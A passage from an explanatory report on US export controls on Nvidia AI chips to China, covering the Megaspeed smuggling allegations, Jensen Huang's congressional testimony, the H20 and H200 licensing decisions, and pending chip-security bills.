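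Huang may have meant only that Nvidia itself had no proof. His statement was at least arguable in May, because Singapore had not traced its servers to China and the three American cases were not yet public. After the guilty pleas in Texas, it could no longer be defended as a claim about the trade in general. When the Financial Times published its findings in July, Nvidia also argued that building data centres from smuggled products made no technical or economic sense because the company supported only authorised products. That gave buyers a reason to prefer legal chips, but many could not get them.

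Huang told senators in December 2026 that he had learned in 2024 of a US government investigation into whether Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore, was diverting chips to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). By that account, he had another reason for caution in May 2025.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed runs data centres in South-East Asia and had become one of Nvidia's largest customers there. In October 2025 The New York Times reported that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia technology and that American officials were investigating the company. Nvidia replied that its staff had visited Megaspeed's sites and found a small commercial cloud business that the rules allowed. Cloud companies outside China could generally rent computing power to Chinese customers legally, so a central question was whether Megaspeed's chips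 had physically moved to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

The matter reached Congress in late 2026, after reports of a personal relationship between Jensen Huang and Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. US officials say she had contact with a Chinese intelligence agency. The relationship matters to the export inquiry mainly because it might have affected how closely Nvidia checked a customer or what the company lobbied for. Jensen Huang testified that he never believed she was a spy and that she had not lobbied him to oppose tighter controls.

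Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’* that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a generation newer than the H200, turned up in late November in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. If the report is right, restricted chips reached China. Showing whether they had passed through Megaspeed would require purchase and shipping records.

### Huang's interview with the House

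On 1 December 2026, the chairs and senior Democrats of the Select Committee and the Foreign Affairs Committee questioned Huang under oath for nearly 12 hours. In a written opening statement, he denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China. He also wrote that, "to the best of my knowledge", Megaspeed had not diverted chips. Both denials depend on what Nvidia knew or believed, so they could be true even if Megaspeed had sent chips to China.

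Members gave their own accounts that evening. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) announced that Huang "finally admits" that diversion exists, but its explanation was only that he had seen reports of smuggling, did not deny them, and called the matter a "complex problem". When members asked whether he stood by his 2025 statement, he pointed to Nvidia's compliance procedures. Moolenaar said that in the same testimony Huang dropped his "longstanding argument" that smuggling was "fake news" and softened his opposition to legislation (House Select Committee on China).

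The committees released the 253-page transcript on 4 December. Huang told them that Nvidia's site visits had found no evidence for the smuggling claims against Megaspeed, according to NPR's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026). He said that he had learned only afterwards that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in 2025, and that he did not know why. He also described "too many points of leakages" between Nvidia and the data centres. Because of this gap, Nvidia's revenue figures cannot rule out smuggling through Singapore.

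The Foreign Affairs Committee counted 138 answers of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know". According to the committee, Huang could not say how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, how much revenue the sales brought in, what checks Nvidia had made or why it stopped selling. The answers should all be in Nvidia's records, even if he does not remember them.

The excerpts that the two chairmen chose to publicise had little to do with smuggling. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) covers six subjects. In one, Huang agrees that the country needs to combat smuggling and have strong licensing rules. The other five are his security clearance, his knowledge of Chinese spying, human rights, Taiwan and Alice Huang. These support the chairmen's charge of "willful blindness" more than they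 support any finding about where the chips went.

On the day the committees released the transcript, Nvidia told financial regulators that its internal investigation of Huang's conduct had found material weaknesses in its controls over financial reporting. It delayed its quarterly filing. The weaknesses give the committee more reason to ask for the records behind Nvidia's earlier sales figures, though they don't show that those figures were wrong.

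### Tim Teter's interview

Huang had repeatedly told the House members that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, was responsible for export compliance and for checking customers. The two committees interviewed Teter for nine hours on 2 December. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs Foreign Affairs, said afterwards that Teter had "absolutely" contradicted Huang (Paoletto, 2026, *Nvidia lawyer 'absolutely' contradicted Jensen Huang*). Mast also thought Teter had not known about Huang's relationship with Alice Huang. Nvidia said Teter's testimony built on Huang's and that he had answered questions about its compliance programme.

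Moolenaar alleged "multiple discrepancies" between Huang and Teter over security policies, chip diversion and military use of Nvidia's chips (House Select Committee on China). However, he quoted no conflicting answers on diversion. His one concrete comparison was that Huang took his own laptop and phone to China, whereas Teter used loaned devices. This suggests that Nvidia's lawyer took the risk of spying more seriously than its chief executive did, but it has no bearing on smuggling.

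Moolenaar also wrote that Teter could not answer questions about "the Alice Huang smuggling ring", a phrase that presents as fact something investigators have not yet established. But if his account is accurate, the interview exposed a problem with Nvidia's defence, because the chief executive deferred to Teter, the company's lawyer, on compliance, and Teter could not explain its most disputed customer.

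### Huang before the Senate

Huang made his clearest concession in public the next day, before the Senate Banking Committee. Its chair, Tim Scott of South Carolina, asked whether Megaspeed "or someone else" was smuggling chips. Huang replied that, to his regret, he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to the transcript in *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026). He did not name Megaspeed. He then described the supply chain again and offered to work with the government.

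Huang abandoned his general denial of 2025 but did not accept the specific allegation. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*) and defended his past remarks, saying, "I made statements that were truthful" (Bell, 2026, *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*). Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the Senate Banking Committee's senior Democrat, accused him of lying about smuggling and Megaspeed. She said he had claimed to have counted every one of Megaspeed's chips.

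His new details about Megaspeed weakened that claim. He said that at some point after he learned of the government's investigation, Nvidia discovered that Megaspeed did not want Nvidia to look into some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centres. Nvidia put the company on the no-sell list in June 2025. Inspectors who can't see all the chips can't establish that none are missing, so the clean site visits Huang had described to the House are weak evidence in Megaspeed's favour. Two days earlier, he had said he did not know why Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. He may have learned more in between, or Megaspeed's refusal may not have been the reason. Nvidia's internal correspondence should show which.

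*Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) shows that Scott told Nvidia to preserve all its relevant documents. The Commerce Department's files may matter as much. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Huang's defence is that Nvidia did not know of any diversion, and that a Republican senator has demanded the department's letters to the company, which would show what officials had told it. Warren alleged that the department had cleared Nvidia's exports and reportedly silenced investigators looking into Megaspeed. Commerce Secretary Lutnick agreed to testify in open session, and the Senate committee authorised a subpoena in case he does not appear on 17 December.

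## What the committee asked for, and what became rules and bills

The committee ended its April 2025 report on DeepSeek with recommendations. BIS could carry out some of them itself, while others needed a new law or money from Congress.

| Recommendation, April 2025 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Control the H20 and similar chips | Licence requirement since 9 April 2025; licensed sales allowed since July 2025 |
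| Control remote access to American chips | A condition of H200 licences; the Remote Access Security Act is not law |
| Pay whistleblowers who report export violations | Not among the committee's 2026 recommendations or the three chip bills in the Senate's defence package |
| Consider making chipmakers track end users and report them to BIS | Customer screening is a condition of H200 licences; the committee did not repeat the wider proposal in 2026 |
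| Require location verification for exports to countries with a high risk of diversion | The Chip Security Act is in the Senate's defence package but is not law |
| Increase funding for BIS | The committee still called export enforcement under-resourced in 2026 |

The H20 requirement came before this list, so the report cannot have caused it. An earlier letter might have.

### The H20 ban and its reversal

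On 29 January 2025 Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi wrote to Michael Waltz, the national security adviser. President Trump had ordered a review of export controls nine days earlier, and they asked that it consider restricting the H20 and other chips suited to inference. In the letter, which the House Select Committee on China published, they also rejected the view that DeepSeek's success proved the controls useless, pointing out that the company's founder had called the American embargo on high-end chips a major obstacle.

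The licence requirement came ten weeks after the letter, and Nvidia disclosed it on 15 April. The letter may have had some influence, since the requirement matched its request, but the review had begun earlier and DeepSeek's release had alarmed Washington independently of the committee. The government also gave Nvidia a different reason for the requirement, that the H20 might end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

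In July the government agreed to license H20 sales again. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the administration had promised this to China as part of a deal on rare-earth magnets. China dominates the supply of these magnets, which American carmakers and arms manufacturers need. Lutnick's explanation suggests that trade bargaining was the main cause of the reversal and that the administration had come to treat the H20 as something it could trade. In August Trump said the United States would take 15 per cent of the revenue from the chip sales.

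Moolenaar objected in a letter to Lutnick on 18 July. He alone signed it for the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025). He thought officials were wrong to compare the H20 with America's best chips and should compare it with what China could make in quantity. A Commerce official had estimated that Huawei could make about 200,000 advanced chips in 2025, while American companies expected to deploy more than 14 million.

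He also alleged that Chinese companies were using H20s to build supercomputers illegally. Under US rules, a seller needs a licence to supply a Chinese supercomputer even with chips that are otherwise unrestricted. One test for a supercomputer is whether it can perform 32-bit calculations at 200 petaflops, or 200,000 teraflops. At about 44 teraflops per H20, reaching that threshold takes about 4,545 chips, which Moolenaar rounded to 4,550.

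Moolenaar did not state the number format, although the result depends on it. Developers mostly train AI with shorter number formats, which the H20 processes much faster. At 8 bits it reaches 296 teraflops, so 676 chips would meet the threshold if the rule counted that format.

His example was Tencent, which had reportedly trained its Hunyuan-Large model on H20s. He considered it almost certain that Tencent had used "one or more" clusters above the threshold, but gave no count of its chips. The rule applies to computing power within 41,600 cubic feet, so chips spread across several buildings might not qualify. Even so, the threshold is low for a large Chinese company. The 30,000 H20s that SemiAnalysis attributed to DeepSeek would be enough for six clusters above the threshold.

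### A limit tied to China's own chips

By August, Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, had stopped asking for a complete ban. In a letter to Lutnick on 25 August, he accepted that selling chips to China could keep it dependent on American hardware (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). He proposed a "rolling technical threshold", under which American companies could sell China chips no more than slightly better than the best China could make at commercial scale. BIS would set the limit using total computing power, computing power per unit of area, link speed and memory speed. Intelligence agencies would assess China's chips every year, and the limit would rise as those chips improved.

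A second limit would cap China's total computing power at 10 per cent of America's. Without it, China could make up for the weakness of individual permitted chips by buying more of them. Moolenaar wanted BIS to count the chips China made and imported, and to consider the total when deciding on licences.

How strict this would be depends on whether BIS counted only the chips added that year or everything already installed, and Moolenaar's wording could support either method. He put American deployment in 2025 at about 14 million chips and Huawei's production at no more than 200,000. If all the chips were equally powerful and BIS counted only that year's additions, China's limit would be 1.4 million, leaving room for 1.2 million imports. Epoch AI, a research group whose data Moolenaar later cited, put America's share of the world's AI computing power at about 75 per cent and China's at about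 15 per cent. On those figures, if BIS counted everything installed, China already had twice its allowance, and BIS would have to refuse every application until America had pulled further ahead.

The letter also asked that the same technical limit apply to chips that Chinese customers rented through American cloud companies, and that American buyers have priority over Chinese ones.

### The H200 decision

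In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 per cent of the proceeds. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) places the decision after an October summit at which Trump and Xi Jinping discussed China's purchases of American chips. By the BIS measure, the H200 has nearly seven times the computing power of the H20, so the decision went against what the committee had asked for that year.

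The administration had a technical argument as well as a commercial one. In his reply of 12 December, published by the House Select Committee on China, Moolenaar quoted a Bloomberg report that White House officials had found Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system performed as well as a comparable Nvidia system built with Blackwell chips. They also expected Huawei to make "a few million" of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026. On this reasoning, if Huawei can supply Chinese developers anyway, a ban costs Nvidia revenue and does little to slow China. Nvidia has long argued that developers who leave its software for Huawei's may never return, and that Huawei would spend the income on better chips.

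Moolenaar replied that Huawei's system used 384 chips and Nvidia's used 72, and that total computing power mattered more than the performance of one system. Analysts had found that critical parts of the 910C came from TSMC in Taiwan and from two South Korean companies. Huawei could no longer use TSMC and would have to make the chip in China, and he doubted that it could do so at scale. He asked to see the administration's analysis by 15 January.

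Moolenaar's argument about quantity is stronger than his argument about quality. In its 2026 report, the House Select Committee on the CCP wrote that Huawei's 910C is generally considered comparable to the H100, which the H200 improves on only in memory. Under Moolenaar's own August proposal, the H200 might therefore have qualified as only a modest improvement if Huawei could make the 910C in large numbers. The disagreement is about how many chips Huawei would make. The government had forecast 200,000 or fewer for 2025 and millions for 2026.

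BIS released the H200 rule on 13 January 2026. It replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review, subject to volume limits, customer screening, remote-access controls and testing in the United States. Exporters must also certify that their sales to China will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from American customers.

Some of these conditions resemble the August letter, particularly the priority for American buyers. But in a 14 January letter that the House Select Committee on China published, Moolenaar praised the certification and compared it to the GAIN AI Act, a bipartisan bill with the same purpose. The idea therefore had other sponsors in Congress, and BIS could have taken it from them. None of the conditions the committee lists would limit China to 10 per cent of America's computing power.

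Moolenaar then used the certification to argue against the sales. The H200 needs a type of memory that Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips also use, and all three major makers of that memory had warned of shortages. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, while Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock. To fill the orders, Nvidia would have to build about 1.3 million more, using memory that American customers wanted.

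This is a good objection to the full order but a weaker one to the first deliveries. According to the committee's 2026 report, Beijing approved purchases that could bring more than 400,000 H200s to leading Chinese companies, and Nvidia could have supplied those chips from stock. On the BIS scale, they would equal about 2.7 million H20s.

### How the Chip Security Act would find a chip

The committee had more allies on location verification. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, and Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in the House. The bill would require security mechanisms on advanced AI chips exported from the United States and, according to the 2026 report, would let the Commerce Department choose the technical method.

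One method checks a chip's location by timing its reply to a trusted server. The server sends the chip a random message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key so that no other device can answer for it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 2,000 kilometres and the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in mainland China, although it could still be in Malaysia or Indonesia.

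A quick reply is good evidence that a chip is close, because a smuggler can delay a reply but cannot make it travel faster than light. A slow reply may only mean that the network is congested. If a chip stops replying, it could be broken, switched off or smuggled, and inspectors would have to find out which. The check would at least show them which chips to investigate. That would have helped the inspectors in the Megaspeed affair.

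Nvidia has been the main opponent of the bill, according to a former congressional staff member quoted in The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026). The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group that includes Nvidia, argued that this and the other chip bills could make American companies less competitive and complicate export policy. Foreign buyers may also suspect that a chip that reports its location can spy on them or be shut down remotely. China raised security concerns about Nvidia's chips in the summer of 2025.

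A timing check works without access to the customer's data or a way to switch the chip off, so the suspicion applies more to how a company builds the feature than to the idea itself. Nvidia has built optional software that estimates location from similar delays, so it is hard to argue that the method is impractical. The effects on cost and competitiveness are harder to judge until Commerce chooses a method.

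In its DeepSeek report, the committee had asked BIS to require on-chip location verification in countries with a high risk of diversion, and the Chip Security Act has the same aim. But the committee may have promoted the idea rather than originated it. In June 2025 it described its own AI policy framework as "building on" the Act (House Select Committee on the CCP, *ICYMI*, 2025). In the same newsletter, the committee says that Commerce announced a new centre for AI standards "following" a committee letter, but the only evidence it gives of a connection is the order of events.

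### Licences and rented chips

BIS allowed H200 sales by changing its own rules, without a vote in Congress. The AI OVERWATCH Act would make such a change harder by writing into law a licence requirement for advanced chips bound for China and other "countries of concern". The version introduced in the House would also give congressional committees 30 days to review a licence and potentially block it.

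Neither this bill nor location verification would stop a Chinese company from renting chips abroad. The committee's 2026 report cites press reports that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was using a company called Aolani Cloud to deploy about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia. The B200 belongs to the Blackwell generation, which Nvidia may not sell to China. If the reports are right, all of those chips could pass a location check because they would be where their exporter said they were.

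The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS restrict cloud access as it restricts exports, but BIS would still have to write the rules. The committee believed BIS could start under its existing powers, by restricting what American cloud companies do and how foreign buyers use exported chips. Its report called current restrictions on cloud access "non-existent", although it also described remote-access conditions on H200 licences. In August 2025 Moolenaar wanted to let Chinese customers rent chips up to a limit, but by 2026 the committee wanted to prohibit their cloud access.

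The committee's report urged Congress to pass six bills. One of them, the SCALE Act, would base export limits on China's production capacity, much as Moolenaar had proposed in August 2025. The MATCH Act would press allies to join nationwide controls on important chipmaking tools, and have Washington act alone if they refused. The bill closely follows the committee's October 2025 report on toolmakers. These similarities are the best evidence that the committee shaped either bill.

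The report also proposed that chief executives personally certify applications for high-risk exports and attest that their companies had made reasonable checks on their customers. They would be liable for false statements made knowingly or recklessly.

### The bills in the defence package

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved three of the chip bills in 2026: AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH. In July, senators moved to add all three to their version of the fiscal 2027 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill. Legislators often attach other measures to the NDAA because Congress almost always passes it. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had secured a place for AI OVERWATCH in the Senate version, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026)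 reported that China's embassy objected to all three bills.

A provision in the Senate's version of the defence bill might not become law, because the two chambers still had to agree on one text. The House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The Senate Armed Services Committee had approved a version by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

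By 6 December 2026, the three bills were still candidates for that text, and none had become law. The Remote Access Security Act, which was not one of the three in the Senate's package, had not become law either. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reports that legislators were also pressing for that act.

The bills were already under discussion in late October, when White House officials gave congressional staff their views on the export measures, according to The Information's *Nvidia’s Next Headache*. The scandal over Huang's relationship with Alice Huang broke in November and gave the bills new momentum. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of a "developing consensus" on limiting chip exports. On 3 December, the day Huang testified to the Senate, Tim Scott backed the bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip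 Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Scott's support matters because his Banking Committee handles export controls.

Some critics of the bills feared that Congress would overreact. Writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank, Castro (2026) argued in *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal* that sweeping restrictions would weaken American chipmakers and help their Chinese competitors. He preferred targeted enforcement. The Chip Security Act comes closest to that because it would help BIS enforce existing limits, while AI OVERWATCH could stop sales that BIS wants to allow.

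Trump's position remained the main uncertainty. He had publicly supported Huang, and called him twice in November while Huang was briefly absent as Nvidia's chief executive, as Mollman and Feldman reported. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution nevertheless thought Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill, because he wanted the military spending. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, saw up to a 65 per cent chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass (Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026)). He expected legislators to make concessions to pass them.
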